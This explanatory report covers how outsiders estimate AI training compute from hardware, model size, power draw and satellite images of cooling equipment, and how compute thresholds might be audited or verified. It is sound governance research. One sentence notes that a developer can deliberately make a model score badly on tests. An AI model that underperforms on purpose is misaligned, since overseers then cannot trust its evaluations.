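# Estimating AI training compute from power, chip counts and spending

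## How a training run's operations are counted

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations that computers perform to train an AI model. Researchers use it as the standard measure of a training run's size. Lawmakers have begun to use it in legislation because models trained with more compute tend to be more capable, and because a developer can calculate it before training ends. Developers seldom report it, according to *Training Compute Thresholds* (Erben, Negele and colleagues, 2025), a study for the Joint Research Centre, the European Commission's science service. Outsiders therefore have to estimate it from how much electricity a data center can draw, how many chips a company owns or rents, or how much money it has spent. Converting any of these into a number of operations requires multiplying by several factors, some of which are guesses.

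### Units

A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication. FLOP/s, floating-point operations per second, is a measure of speed, though writers often use "FLOPs" for both. Training consists mostly of multiplying two numbers and adding the product to a running sum. Some software counts these two steps as one operation, while chip makers count them as two. *Estimation*, the documentation for the research group Epoch AI's large public database of AI models, also counts them as two. Mixing the two conventions introduces an error of a factor of two.

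An AI chip is a processor specialized for this kind of arithmetic, such as an Nvidia GPU, a Google TPU or an Amazon Trainium. Its data sheet lists a peak speed, which is higher for number formats that use fewer bits per number. For the H100, Nvidia lists 989 trillion FLOP/s in 16-bit format and 1,979 trillion in 8-bit. To add up chips of different makes, Epoch AI's *Methodology* for its data center database converts them into H100-equivalents by dividing each chip's peak 8-bit speed by the H100's. Nvidia normally advertises speeds "with sparsity", which are twice the speeds that apply to most uses.

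No chip sustains its peak speed through a training run. It sits idle while data arrives from memory or from other chips, and some calculations cannot start until others finish. Utilization is the share of a chip's peak speed that goes into useful training operations, typically 30 to 50% in large runs. A chip-hour is one chip reserved or running for one hour, so a thousand chips running for a day make 24,000 chip-hours.

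Epoch AI divides a data center's power into nested layers: the AI chips, the servers that hold them, all the computing equipment including network switches, and the whole facility including cooling and lighting. IT power is the third layer, the power that all the computing equipment can draw. Power usage effectiveness, or PUE, is the facility's total power divided by its IT power. At a PUE of 1.2, a site needs 120 megawatts to run 100 megawatts of computers.

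### Counting from the hardware

The first way to count multiplies four numbers:

*training compute = number of chips × peak FLOP/s per chip × duration in seconds × utilization*

The European Commission (2025) gives the same formula, C = N · L · H · U, in its guidelines for companies that fall under the EU's AI Act. If a run uses several types of chip, the peak speed H becomes an average weighted by the number of each type. If the number of chips changes partway through, the developer calculates each period separately and adds the results. The number format affects the total only through the peak speed. An 8-bit operation counts as one FLOP, the same as a 16-bit operation, in both the Commission's guidelines and Epoch AI's database.

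Published inputs are often incomplete, so analysts have to estimate the missing ones. OpenAI disclosed that its largest ImageGPT model, a 2020 system for generating images, took roughly 2,500 days of work by a single V100, an older Nvidia chip, but didn't give the number format or the utilization. Epoch AI assumed 30% utilization and 16-bit numbers, because a large company would probably have used the faster format. The V100's peak speed in that format is 125 trillion FLOP/s, and a day has 86,400 seconds, so the estimate is 2,500 × 86,400 × 125 trillion × 0.3, or 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP.

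The method works for any training technique, including elaborate ones in which a model generates and searches through its own data, because all of that work takes chip time. For the same reason, the formula cannot separate activities that share the same chips.

### Counting from the model

The second way ignores the machines and counts the arithmetic that the model itself requires:

*training compute ≈ 6 × active parameters × training tokens*

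Parameters are the adjustable numbers inside a model, and tokens are the words or pieces of words that make up the training text. For each token, training involves a forward pass, in which the model predicts the next token, and a backward pass, which calculates how each parameter should change to improve the prediction.

The 6 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter in the forward pass and 4 in the backward pass. A layer with parameter matrix W and input x has output y = Wx. In the forward pass, the layer multiplies each parameter by one element of the input and adds the product to a running sum, which takes 2 operations per parameter. The backward pass calculates how the prediction error E depends on each parameter, ∂E/∂W = (∂E/∂y)xᵀ, and on the layer's input, ∂E/∂x = Wᵀ(∂E/∂y). The preceding layer's backward pass uses the second result. Epoch AI's *Estimating training compute of deep learning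 models* explains that each of these two calculations takes about as many operations as the forward pass, so the backward pass adds 4 operations per parameter.

Developers sometimes freeze part of a model and train only the rest. A frozen parameter still takes part in the forward pass and still passes the error back, but the run doesn't need to compute how it should change. Erben and colleagues therefore count 4 operations per token for it instead of 6. Updating the parameters adds little to the total, because it happens once per batch, and a batch in a large run can hold millions of tokens.

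Mixture-of-experts models send each token through only some of their parameters, and the formula counts only these active parameters. A developer who announces a model's total size may not have disclosed the active count. A token counts each time the model reads it during training. One small model among the Commission's examples had only 61 billion tokens of data but went through them 164 times, for a total of about 10 trillion training tokens.

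The formula's main omission is attention, the mechanism by which a language model relates each token to the others in the same text. The number of operations attention requires grows with the length of the text as well as the number of parameters. The omission is small for texts of ordinary length.

### Llama 3.1 405B, counted both ways

Llama 3.1 405B, which Meta released in July 2024, is now an old model, but it makes a good test because Meta published the inputs to both formulas.

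*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Llama Team, Meta, 2024) describes a model with 405 billion parameters, all of them active. Its pre-training, the main stage of training, used 15.6 trillion tokens. Six times 405 billion times 15.6 trillion is 3.79 × 10^25, which matches the 3.8 × 10^25 FLOP that Meta reports.

Erben and colleagues compared this simple count with a detailed one that accounts for text length. Most of the training used texts of about 8,000 tokens, and about 5% of it used texts of 131,000. The detailed count came to 4.06 × 10^25 operations, a difference of about 6%. Nvidia's figures for the same model are also higher than the simple count. They give 2.17 × 10^16 operations for training on one text of 8,192 tokens, or 2.65 trillion per token, which is 9% more than the 2.43 trillion given by six times the parameter count. Neither difference matters much to an outsider, whose other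 inputs are far less certain.

The hardware count starts with the 30.84 million H100-hours listed in Meta's model card. (The card's text also gives 39.3 million hours, but that figure covers three models and would overstate the count by more than a quarter.) Multiplying the chip-hours by 3,600 seconds and by the 16-bit peak of 989 trillion FLOP/s gives 1.10 × 10^26 operations, which is what the chips could have performed at full speed. Meta measured a utilization of 43% on 8,192 chips, 41% on 16,384 chips, and 38% on 16,384 chips when training on the longest texts. The total is 4.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 41% utilization, 4.7 × 10^25 at 43%, and 4.2 × 10^25 at 38%.

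So the hardware count is 19% above the simple count and 11% above the detailed one. Lost time may explain some of the gap. Over one 54-day period the run stopped 466 times, mostly because of faulty equipment, and Meta estimates that somewhat over 90% of elapsed time went into useful training. If the published chip-hours include the stoppages, which is unclear from the model card, the hardware count drops to a little over 4 × 10^25 and nearly matches the detailed count. This close match is probably partly luck, because the card gives one figure for all of the model's training. The hours may therefore also include later stages, when Meta tuned the model to follow instructions, while the 3.8 × 10^25 covers only pre-training.

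A gap of this size is normal. Erben and colleagues report that the two counts typically differed by a factor of 1.4 among 23 models whose developers disclosed enough for both methods. A single wrong assumption can cause a larger error. Suppose someone had Meta's chip-hours and the right utilization but assumed that the training used 8-bit numbers. They would take the H100's peak as 1,979 trillion operations per second and arrive at 9 × 10^25 operations, twice the correct hardware count.

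Epoch AI prefers the count from the model whenever the inputs are available, because it needs no assumption about utilization. Erben and colleagues recommend the hardware count to regulators because developers guard their model designs and the size of their training data more closely than their use of chips, and because the companies that supply computing capacity can check the chip figures at least roughly.

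### The chain from outside

For most leading models, an outsider knows neither the parameter and token counts nor the chip-hours, and so must estimate the chip-hours from something visible. Dividing a data center's total power by its PUE gives its IT power. Dividing the IT power by the power each chip needs, including its share of the servers and network, gives the number of chips. Multiplying the number of chips by each chip's peak speed gives the site's computing capacity. The analyst then has to estimate what share of that capacity one training run occupied and for how long, which gives the chip-hours, and how many operations each chip-hour yielded.

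Hardware spending divided by a price per chip gives the number of chips, while a rental bill divided by an hourly price per chip gives chip-hours directly.

| Link | Calculation | What an outsider can usually see |
|---|---|---|
| Power to chips | facility power ÷ PUE ÷ IT power per chip | Buildings, cooling equipment and often permits; the chip type is frequently an inference |
| Money to chips or chip-hours | spending ÷ price | Some totals; seldom the negotiated price |
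| Chips to capacity | chips × peak FLOP/s | Peak speeds, from data sheets, once the chip type is clear |
| Capacity to one run | chips × share × hours | Very little |
| Chip-hours to operations | 3,600 × peak FLOP/s × utilization | Peak speeds, but seldom the number format or the utilization |

An outsider can correctly work out the number of chips in a cluster from its power and still overestimate a training run's compute, because the run may not use all of them. Better satellite images would not correct this error. Meta's cluster had 24,576 H100s in one building, each rated at 700 watts. Epoch AI multiplies chip power by 1.82 to allow for the rest of the server and by a PUE of roughly 1.09 for a facility of that date, which gives about 34 megawatts for the cluster. An outsider who knew that figure and the type of chip could divide by the same two factors and the chip's rated power to get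 the right number of chips. But *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* reports that the run never used more than 16,384 of them. With that many chips, the published chip-hours come to 78 days. An outsider who knew the 78 days and the 41% utilization, but assumed that the run used the whole cluster, would estimate 6.8 × 10^25 FLOP, 50% more than the hardware count from Meta's own records.

The same gap exists today at much larger sites. Epoch AI acknowledges that even a perfect analysis of a data center may not show who uses it or what portion they use. AI companies rent much of their capacity, often under secret agreements. Observers outside the building also can't see how a company divides its chips between the final training run, which produces a released model, and experiments, data generation and runs it later abandons.

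Because the links are multiplied together, an error in one changes the total by the same factor, so it makes sense to express uncertainty as a factor too. An error factor of 2 with 90% probability means there is a 90% chance that the true value lies between half and twice the estimate. The relevant legal thresholds are 10^25 FLOP in the European Union and 10^26 FLOP in California and New York. According to the European Commission's *General FAQ*, the AI Act presumes that a model above the EU threshold is among the most capable.

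## Four views of what outside estimates can support

Whether an error of a factor of 2 or 3 matters depends on what the estimate is for. A regulator can tolerate it when deciding which companies to write to, but probably not when it has to show that a particular model crossed 10^25 FLOP, at least if the estimate is anywhere near that threshold.

People who work on the subject take four broad positions. Some think outside estimates are good enough to pick out very large training runs and prompt questions. Others want auditors to check the developer's own records. Some would limit the hardware itself, because inspectors can count chips. Others think training compute is the wrong thing to regulate, however well anyone measures it.

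One person can hold more than one of these positions. Lennart Heim co-wrote both the Joint Research Centre's study, which finds uses for rough outside estimates, and a plan for international verification that gives satellite images only a supporting role. The study deals with companies that might under-report, while the plan deals with states determined to cheat.

### Sorting large runs from the rest

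Erben and colleagues want a compute threshold to identify the 10 to 20 most advanced models, which a regulator would then examine properly. They don't expect it to measure danger precisely. Mistakes near the threshold matter less under that plan, because the AI Act also lets the EU's AI Office classify a model below it as a systemic risk. The hardware count suits this purpose, even though it reveals little about a model's design.

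One proposal is that regulators keep a map of large computing clusters and their owners. Some of this information is already public. Meta, for example, announced that it was acquiring 350,000 H100s. Governments could also require reports from cluster owners and chip sellers, and fall back on satellite images and energy data when they suspect persistent fraud. If a company has a cluster big enough to train a model above the threshold but has reported no such model, the regulator has a reason to ask whether it trained one.

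Regulators can also use rough figures to check what a company does report. Erben and colleagues would have developers submit compute counts based on both the hardware and the model, and the regulator could add a third estimate based on the energy used in training. They would treat a mismatch as evidence of non-compliance only if it were implausibly large, for example more than a factor of ten, because honest counts often differ somewhat. They also concede that these comparisons would not detect fraud, since nobody outside the company has access to the hardware.

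Epoch AI's public tracking already links 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to their owners, according to *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026), a survey of ways to enforce AI agreements. Epoch AI's separate catalog of data centers, which covers only large sites, gives the location of 15% of the chips.

Epoch AI tries to estimate who uses AI chips as well as who owns them. *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* puts OpenAI's share at 10 to 15% of the world's working AI capacity at the end of 2025, including research, training and serving users. OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half. These figures depend partly on accounting, because when a cloud company sells access to a developer's model, it's debatable whose compute that is. According to Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation*, Anthropic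 pays for this capacity and books all of the revenue, while OpenAI, before 2026, booked only 20% of the revenue and didn't pay for the chips. Epoch AI follows each company's treatment, so the same kind of work can count toward one developer's total and not the other's.

Despite these problems, the estimates can still sort companies by computing capacity. At 40% utilization and in 16-bit format, 100,000 H100s can perform 10^26 operations in about a month, while 1,000 would need about eight years. No plausible mistake about utilization or bookkeeping would close that gap. But the comparison only identifies companies that could have trained a very large model, so a regulator still has to find out which of them did.

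### Records checked by auditors

Under the EU AI Act, developers already calculate their own models' training compute. A developer must notify the Commission within two weeks of learning that a model has crossed the threshold or will cross it, and must supply evidence. Erben and colleagues think a developer knows this with reasonable certainty shortly before the main training run, once it has committed the chips. They would ask the developer for the number and type of chips, the expected utilization, the number format, and the shortest and longest planned duration. Outsiders have to guess most of these. The Commission can demand further documents, which the developer also writes.

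Cloud companies' billing records could provide a partial check. They show how many chips a customer had and for how long, which gives an upper limit on the size of a training run. Erben and colleagues point out that a developer could split its work among several cloud companies, and that the check is less useful when the developer and the cloud company belong to the same corporate group. About 75% of data centers are outside Europe, and the Commission would need other governments' help for those.

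*Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool* (Lifland, 2026), from the research group AI Futures Project, proposes a more demanding system in which AI companies regularly report how they divide their compute and outside auditors verify the reports. The aim is to slow AI development, which goes well beyond enforcing a threshold, but the argument also applies to thresholds. A company can evade almost any restriction by doing the forbidden work on chips that nobody is watching. Auditors therefore have to check that the chips they can see are doing what the company says, and that there are no others. Even a simple rule that companies need approval before a large training run requires both checks.

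*Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) describes how an AI company could account for its compute. The company would log the chip-hours of every job, along with the type of chip, the time and, for research jobs, the person responsible, the code and the data. People and AI classifiers would then sort the jobs by whether they make AI more capable, and the company would estimate how much of its capacity sat idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with the ratios it used to convert between chip types and an estimate of the error. In the paper's made-up example, 64% of compute goes to research and development that improves capabilities, 19% to serving customers and 7% is idle. Outsiders couldn't work out the training compute of any one model from the published shares, because the 64% combines training with experiments and data generation. An auditor with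 the underlying log could estimate it much more closely.

Dean and Larsen argue that strong auditing could hold the error to about 6%, even if the company were under heavy pressure to cheat. That would be excellent for a rule about shares of compute, but it may not be enough for a limit on a single run. A fleet of 100,000 H100s supplies 876 million chip-hours in a year. If the 6% error consisted of chip-hours that auditors had missed, those 53 million chip-hours would be enough for 7.5 × 10^25 FLOP at 40% utilization in 16-bit format, more than seven times the EU threshold.

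Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, describe an accounting method that addresses this problem. A data center keeps a register of everything its chips do, and inspectors verify it, for instance by rerunning a sample of the jobs. The data center then has to show that the unaccounted chip-hours are too few for a forbidden run. On the same assumptions, 10^25 FLOP takes about 7 million H100-hours, so the owner of the fleet above would have to account for more than 99% of the year's chip-hours. Scher and Thiergart consider this difficult, partly because the rerunning requires computers that both sides trust with their secrets.

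*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) addresses the hardest case, a state that is trying to conceal a violation. It proposes six largely independent layers of verification: security features in the chips, taps on the network between chips, sensors such as power meters, whistleblower programs, interviews with staff, and national intelligence. Inspectors would measure electrical power inside the building and check it against the declared work. Satellite images and open-source information are only "less robust" supplements. Whistleblower programs and interviews need no new technology, but the layers built on chips and sensors still need substantial research. Until that research is done, a determined state could probably get around those layers.

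At least one company, Anthropic, has begun to publish this kind of information. Its *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* includes a snapshot of how the company allocates its compute, and Anthropic plans to have independent on-site evaluators monitor such figures.

### Limits on chips and speed

A limit on cluster size avoids much of the conversion from chip counts to training compute. An inspector who knows the number and type of chips in a room can look up their peak speed without knowing how long a training run lasted, how many of the chips it used or how efficiently they worked.

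*An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) combines such a limit with one on total operations. The draft treaty, written at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, would have the United States and China lead a worldwide ban on training runs above 10^24 FLOP. Runs above 10^22 FLOP would need approval and monitoring, and nobody could keep more than 16 H100-equivalents together outside a monitored facility.

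They defend the cluster limit as a way to make a secret violation "infeasibly slow". They don't argue that operations are hard to count, and in fact call them "relatively easy to define and measure". Sixteen H100s have a combined peak of 1.58 × 10^16 FLOP/s in 16-bit format. Running at that speed without a pause, they would reach 10^24 operations in two years. At 40% utilization, they would take five. Training in 8-bit format would halve both times. The two-year figure requires no guess about utilization, since no cluster can exceed its peak speed.

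Koopmanschap and Barten list speed limits in two other proposals from 2025, *A Narrow Path* by Andrea Miotti and colleagues and *Keep the Future Human* by Anthony Aguirre. Both would ban training above 10^27 FLOP. *A Narrow Path* would cap computing speed at 10^19 FLOP/s, roughly 10,000 H100s, so a run would need at least three years to reach 10^27 FLOP. *Keep the Future Human* would set the cap ten times higher, and a cluster at that speed could reach the same total in 116 days, which is too fast for the speed cap to replace a limit on total compute.

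Tight limits also have drawbacks. Sixteen H100s sold for about $500,000 in 2025, so the draft treaty would affect small companies and university laboratories that could not build a leading model. Violators might also evade the limits by connecting many small clusters over a network. Scher and colleagues try to prevent this by treating chips as one cluster if they share a site, have a fast connection or work on the same job, and by limiting their combined memory.

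A more basic difficulty is finding the chips. Koopmanschap and Barten judge that satellites reliably detect data centers above about 10 megawatts, or roughly 10,000 H100-equivalents, but may miss smaller ones. A hundred H100s fit in a shipping container, so a limit of 16 is far below what an outsider could estimate from power or buildings. Scher and Thiergart would rather track chips from the factory than search for secret data centers, because only a few companies make AI chips and separate sites are increasingly able to train a model together. Chips are easy to count only for an inspector who has access to them or a record of where each one went.

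### Doubts about the target itself

Even a perfect count of operations might be a poor guide to what a model can do. Sara Hooker made an early version of this argument in 2024. In Erben and colleagues' summary, she holds that the link between compute and capability is increasingly unpredictable, with small models often outperforming larger ones. She also objects that a focus on training compute leaves out data quality and better training methods, that thresholds such as 10^25 and 10^26 have no clear scientific justification, and that a fixed number soon goes out of date. Erben and colleagues accept much of this. Their answer is to review the threshold continually and to rely on the AI Office to designate dangerous models that fall below it.

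Better training methods steadily weaken any fixed limit on training compute. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the operations needed for a given level of capability fall by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in a little over two years, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take 10^25. Their proposed treaty would therefore also restrict research into AI algorithms, which they admit is controversial.

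Some improvements take very little compute. In one late stage of training, the developers of Tülu 405B, an openly documented language model, taught it to prefer useful answers. Erben and colleagues estimate that this stage used about 5 × 10^20 FLOP, roughly 1/80,000 of the compute used in the original training, and the model's average test score rose from 58.2 to 61.2. The gain was small, but they warn that methods like this can greatly improve particular skills, possibly including dangerous ones.

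A developer can also shift compute to another model through distillation, in which a small "student" model learns to imitate the outputs of a larger "teacher". Epoch AI's *Three issues undermining compute-based AI policies* gives the example of DistilBERT, an early student model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with 3% of the compute. A full count would include the compute used to train the teacher and generate its outputs, but policies typically count only the student's training.

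The choice of what to include can change an estimate far more than measurement error does. AlphaGo Zero, a program that learned the game of Go by playing against itself, needed 5.4 × 10^13 operations to generate each move and only about 10^11 to learn from it. Leaving out the self-play would make the total more than 500 times smaller. Erben and colleagues would include it, because the moves had little value for training any other model. They would leave out the compute used to generate artificial training data that several models can reuse, although the preamble to the AI Act lists generating such data among the activities to count. Counting hardware doesn't show how much compute went to each of these activities.

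In December 2026 Sam McCandlish of Anthropic warned against rules based on compute alone, noting that most of the Claude models released that year had used no more than 10^26 FLOP. Anthropic nonetheless proposes a cutoff of 10^25 FLOP. On the forum LessWrong, *backslashN's Shortform* (2026) called the disclosure "really bad news" for agreements that depend on verifying compute, since clusters too small for anyone to monitor might soon be enough. Vladimir Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous capabilities require, and that Anthropic's most capable models may well have used more than 10^26 FLOP.

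The alternatives have problems too. Test scores depend on the wording of the questions, and a developer can deliberately make a model score badly. A limit on spending would need rules about whether salaries and failed experiments count, and regular adjustment as computing gets cheaper. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has suggested limits based on pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, objects that this measure misses the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models learn to solve science problems and write code. Pretraining loss is also easy to game. Scher and colleagues would prefer to limit capabilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training, so they settle for limiting compute.

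These objections are serious for anyone who treats a FLOP count as a measure of danger, but much less so for anyone who uses it as a first filter to decide which developers should answer questions.

### The cruxes

Better measurement wouldn't satisfy critics who think compute is the wrong target. The other disagreements turn largely on five questions:

1. How well can outsiders read computing capacity from power, buildings and purchases? Sorting companies by size requires little more than this. Limits on clusters depend on it whenever someone hides chips.
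2. How much useful work does a chip-hour yield? A cap on peak speed avoids the question. An auditor who has verified every chip-hour still needs the utilization and the number format to calculate a total.
3. How much of a company's fleet serves one training run? If the share were similar at most companies, outsiders could assume a typical value and the case for audits would be weaker. If it varies widely, only internal records will do.
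4. How do the errors combine? Independent errors partly cancel out, but an analyst who misidentifies the chip can get both their number and their speed wrong. The answer decides how far above a threshold an estimate must be before it means anything.
5. What level of proof does enforcement need? A request for information can rest on a rough estimate. A fine, or sanctions against another country, would need far more, and the Commission expects developers' own figures to be accurate to within 30%.

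## From megawatts and satellite images to computing capacity

Computers turn almost all the electricity they use into heat, which a large data center has to release outdoors. Its chillers and fans stand around the building or on its roof, where satellites can photograph them. Epoch AI's *Introducing the Frontier Data Centers Hub* (2025), the announcement of its data center database, calls this equipment hard to hide and a key reason that outsiders can find large sites. Epoch AI uses the cooling equipment to estimate how much power a site's computers can draw, then uses that figure to estimate how many chips the site holds.

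Analysts usually start with a lead, such as a company announcement, a news story or a building permit. To confirm that a large building is an AI data center and not a warehouse, they look for cooling units with fans on top, rows of backup generators and a substation nearby.

### From fans to megawatts

Counting fans takes images in which each pixel covers 30 centimeters or less. The researchers identify the type of cooling equipment, count the units, and record features such as the number of fans, their diameter and the floor space each unit takes up. A statistical model then estimates how much heat each unit can remove. Epoch AI fitted the model to manufacturers' specifications for hundreds of cooling products. The rest is arithmetic:

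*cooling capacity = capacity per unit × number of units*

*IT power = cooling capacity ÷ cooling overhead*

*facility power = IT power × peak PUE*

The cooling overhead accounts for heat from power supplies and lighting, which the cooling equipment also has to remove. Cooling capacity is therefore between IT power and facility power, and the overhead is between 1 and the peak PUE.

Peak PUE is the PUE at maximum power. Companies normally publish an average over the year, which tends to be slightly lower because cooling uses the most power on hot days. Google's average across its data centers was 1.09 in 2025, while the Uptime Institute, an industry body, reports an average of 1.44 for data centers of 30 megawatts or more. Epoch AI assumes a peak PUE of 1.2 for the largest cloud companies, such as Google and Amazon, and 1.4 for everyone else, unless it has better evidence about a site. The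 assumed value matters most when an analyst knows only the facility power. A site that can draw 1,000 megawatts has 833 megawatts for its computers at a peak PUE of 1.2, and 714 at 1.4.

At one building of Google's data center in Omaha, Nebraska, the images show seven cooling towers, each with two fans 5.5 meters across. The model estimates their combined cooling capacity at 210.5 megawatts. A permit lists their water flow as 144,480 gallons per minute. Under the industry's standard conversion (3 gallons per minute to a ton of cooling, and 4,396 watts to a ton), that flow equals 211.7 megawatts of cooling, so the model was off by less than 1%.

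That result confirms only the first formula. Epoch AI's *Google Omaha*, the database entry for the site, puts each finished building at 79 megawatts of IT power. Cooling overhead explains only part of the gap, because dividing 210.5 megawatts by the peak PUE of 1.2 still leaves 175 megawatts. Google may have installed much more cooling than its computers need, as a reserve or for later chips. Someone with only the fan count and the formulas would have put the building's IT power at more than twice Epoch AI's figure.

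Mistaking one type of cooling for another can cause an even larger error. The towers in Omaha cool by evaporating water, and each can remove about 30 megawatts of heat. The air-cooled chillers at Colossus 2, a data center xAI built in Memphis, handle less than 2 megawatts each. When Epoch AI first analyzed Microsoft's Fairwater data center in Wisconsin, it mistook air-cooled condensers for evaporative towers, and its model estimated 1.5 gigawatts for one building. Epoch AI expects the entire campus to reach only about 2.3 gigawatts when Microsoft completes it in 2028. The researchers noticed the mistake because the estimate was far too high for a building of that size, but the same mistake at a smaller building might have given a believable number.

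### How accurate the power estimates are

Manufacturers' data suggest that a unit's actual cooling capacity could be anywhere from half to twice the model's estimate, depending on how the operator runs it. Epoch AI hasn't seen errors that large in practice. In the two cases where it learned the true cooling capacity, its estimates were nearly perfect. Where it had a different reference value, such as the IT power implied by a known number of chips, the model's estimates were between 77% and 118% of that value. Epoch AI thinks that 80% of its IT power estimates are within a factor of 1.4 of the truth. For an estimate of 100 megawatts, that means an 80% chance that the true figure is between 71 and 140.

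These error figures may be too optimistic. Epoch AI reduced the largest errors by tuning the model, partly on the same reference data it uses to report the errors, and models tend to do better on the cases they were tuned on than on new ones. Some of the reference values are also estimates, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with a meter reading.

The Federation of American Scientists' *Tracking Hyperscale AI Data Center Growth with Satellite Imagery*, whose author worked on Epoch AI's database, gives a wider range. Epoch AI's calculations for Colossus 1, an older xAI site in Memphis, ran from about 200 to 500 megawatts, compared with a published capacity of 300. Epoch AI has since estimated 340 megawatts of IT power, using both images and Musk's statements about the number of chips. According to Epoch AI's *Colossus 1*, Anthropic announced in May 2026 that it would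 rent the whole site, which it said had more than 300 megawatts and over 220,000 chips. Epoch AI had counted 230,000 chips.

Backup generators and substations can provide a second estimate. Operators generally need an air quality permit for their diesel backup generators, and the permit lists the number of generators and the capacity of each. Their combined capacity often matches the site's peak power, but many of the largest AI data centers now install much less backup than that. At Colossus 1, the local utility had published the capacity of one new substation, 150 megawatts. A second substation of about the same size suggested another 150, and the utility's later statement about xAI's power request gave the same number.

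Stargate Abilene, a Texas data center that OpenAI rents from Oracle, is unusually well documented. Epoch AI had six sources for each building's facility power, including direct reports from companies and its own cooling and chip models. Their figures ranged from 139 to 190 megawatts, and Epoch AI settled on 147. In September 2026, Oracle said that it had delivered six of the eight buildings, totaling 618 megawatts, or 103 megawatts each. Epoch AI's *OpenAI Stargate Abilene* notes that this matches the IT power per building that Crusoe, the site's developer, had reported earlier. The ratio of facility power to IT power is therefore 147 to 103, or 1.43, close to the default peak PUE of 1.4.

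At Colossus 2, satellite images from September 2025 showed 121 chillers, enough to cool about 200 megawatts. SpaceX's filing for its stock market listing describes the first cluster there as approximately 110,000 GB200 chips with 210 megawatts of "compute power". Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* takes this to mean the power of the servers alone, though the filing leaves some room for interpretation. On that reading, adding the network and other computing equipment brings the total to 239 megawatts. The chiller estimate was therefore 5% below the 210-megawatt figure and 16% below the 239-megawatt total. SpaceX's amended filing, the *S-1/A*, puts the two Colossus sites at about one gigawatt of compute power in total and counts the power for running the buildings separately.

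Errors of this size don't prevent analysts from catching a large exaggeration. In January 2026 Musk announced that Colossus 2 had reached one gigawatt, but Epoch AI's satellite image showed cooling for only about 350 megawatts, as Tom's Hardware reported in *Elon Musk's xAI Colossus 2 is nowhere near 1 gigawatt capacity*. By June the site had grown, and Epoch AI estimated that its cooling could support about 850 megawatts of IT power and its power supply about 900. The company's disclosures implied 946.

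Growth this fast makes the date of an estimate important. Until late April 2026, Epoch AI believed that Abilene's third and fourth buildings had started operating on April 1. Then Oracle posted that 200 megawatts were operational, which meant only two buildings were running, and Epoch AI moved the start date of the other two to late May in its *Changelog*. For about three weeks, its figure for the site had been twice the true one, even though it had the power of each building right.

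Analysts look for signs that a finished building is running. At Huawei's Horinger data center in Inner Mongolia, the signs were colored motion artifacts on the fans, water vapor above the cooling towers, and cars parked out front. These signs don't show how many racks inside are full.

### From megawatts to chips

Epoch AI converts IT power into a number of chips with this formula:

*number of chips = IT power ÷ (chip power × server overhead × IT overhead)*

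A 700-watt H100 uses 1,275 watts including its share of the rest of the server. Multiplying by the IT overhead of 1.14, which accounts for computing equipment outside the AI servers, brings the total to 1,453 watts. The newer GB200 uses 1,833 watts including its share of the server, and 2,090 watts with the IT overhead. Including the IT overhead would raise the estimate for Meta's Llama cluster from 34 to 39 megawatts.

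For chips from other makers, Epoch AI usually multiplies the chip's rated power by 1.74, which covers both overheads. It calculated that factor from Nvidia's GB200 server. If Google's or Amazon's servers use less power for supporting hardware, this method underestimates the number of chips in their data centers.

The name GB200 can cause a factor-of-two error. Nvidia uses it for a unit that contains two processors, but people in the industry who mention 50,000 GB200s usually mean 50,000 individual processors. The 2,090-watt figure is for one processor.

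100 megawatts of IT power can run about 69,000 H100s at 1,453 watts each, or about 48,000 GB200s at 2,090 watts each. A GB200 is 2.53 times as fast as an H100 in 8-bit format, so those 48,000 chips have the computing capacity of about 121,000 H100s. For Google's TPU v7, Epoch AI estimates that 125,600 chips run on 210 megawatts at Lake Mariner, a site that Anthropic uses.

| Chip | IT power per chip | Chips on 100 MW | H100-equivalents |
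|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia H100 | 1,453 W | 69,000 | 69,000 |
| Amazon Trainium2 | 871 W | 115,000 | 75,000 |
| Nvidia GB200 | 2,090 W | 48,000 | 121,000 |
| Google TPU v7 | 1,670 W | 60,000 | 140,000 |

An analyst who knows a building's power exactly but can't tell whether it holds H100s or GB200s could misestimate its computing capacity by a factor of about 1.8, which is more than the usual error in power estimates.

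Satellite images don't show which chips a building contains, and owners only sometimes disclose them. When they don't, Epoch AI looks up which chips the owner was buying about three months before the building opened. For a Microsoft data center that opened by the second quarter of 2025, it assumes Nvidia's B200, the processor inside the GB200. For a Google site operating in early 2026, it assumes a mixture of two TPU generations. This method risks circularity because some of Epoch AI's figures on chip ownership, such as those for xAI, come from its analysis of the owner's data centers. Epoch AI therefore uses only ownership data that it obtained in other ways.

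The three finished buildings in Omaha each have an estimated 79 megawatts of IT power, but their computing capacity differs widely. The first, which opened in April 2024, adds 40,000 H100-equivalents to the site's total, the second adds 48,000, and the third, which opened around June 2026, adds 111,000. Epoch AI projects that a fifth building will add about 400,000 in 2028, with no more power than the first.

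A wrong guess about a site's chips can be hard to notice, because the power figure can still look right. Epoch AI's *AI data centers updates*, a log of revisions, records a correction in November 2026 to its estimate for Huawei's data center in Wuhu, China. The power estimate fell only from 199 to 197 megawatts, but the estimated computing capacity fell from 97,000 to 53,000 H100-equivalents. Epoch AI had assumed that the site used about 100,000 of Huawei's Ascend 910C chips. It now lists only 23,000 of them, along with two other Huawei models and about 84,000 Nvidia H20s, a slower chip.

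Comparing sites by power can also be misleading. Horinger has 18% of Colossus 2's IT power but only 7% of its computing capacity, according to Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*. One reason is that Huawei's chips do less work per watt. Another is that Epoch AI assumes about a quarter of the rack space is empty, because the reported occupancy rate for the area is 76%. Amazon's site for Anthropic in New Carlisle, Indiana, has the most IT power of any data center in the database, at 1,037 megawatts to Colossus 2's 946, but it has only 818,000 H100-equivalents, compared with 1.1 million at Colossus 2.

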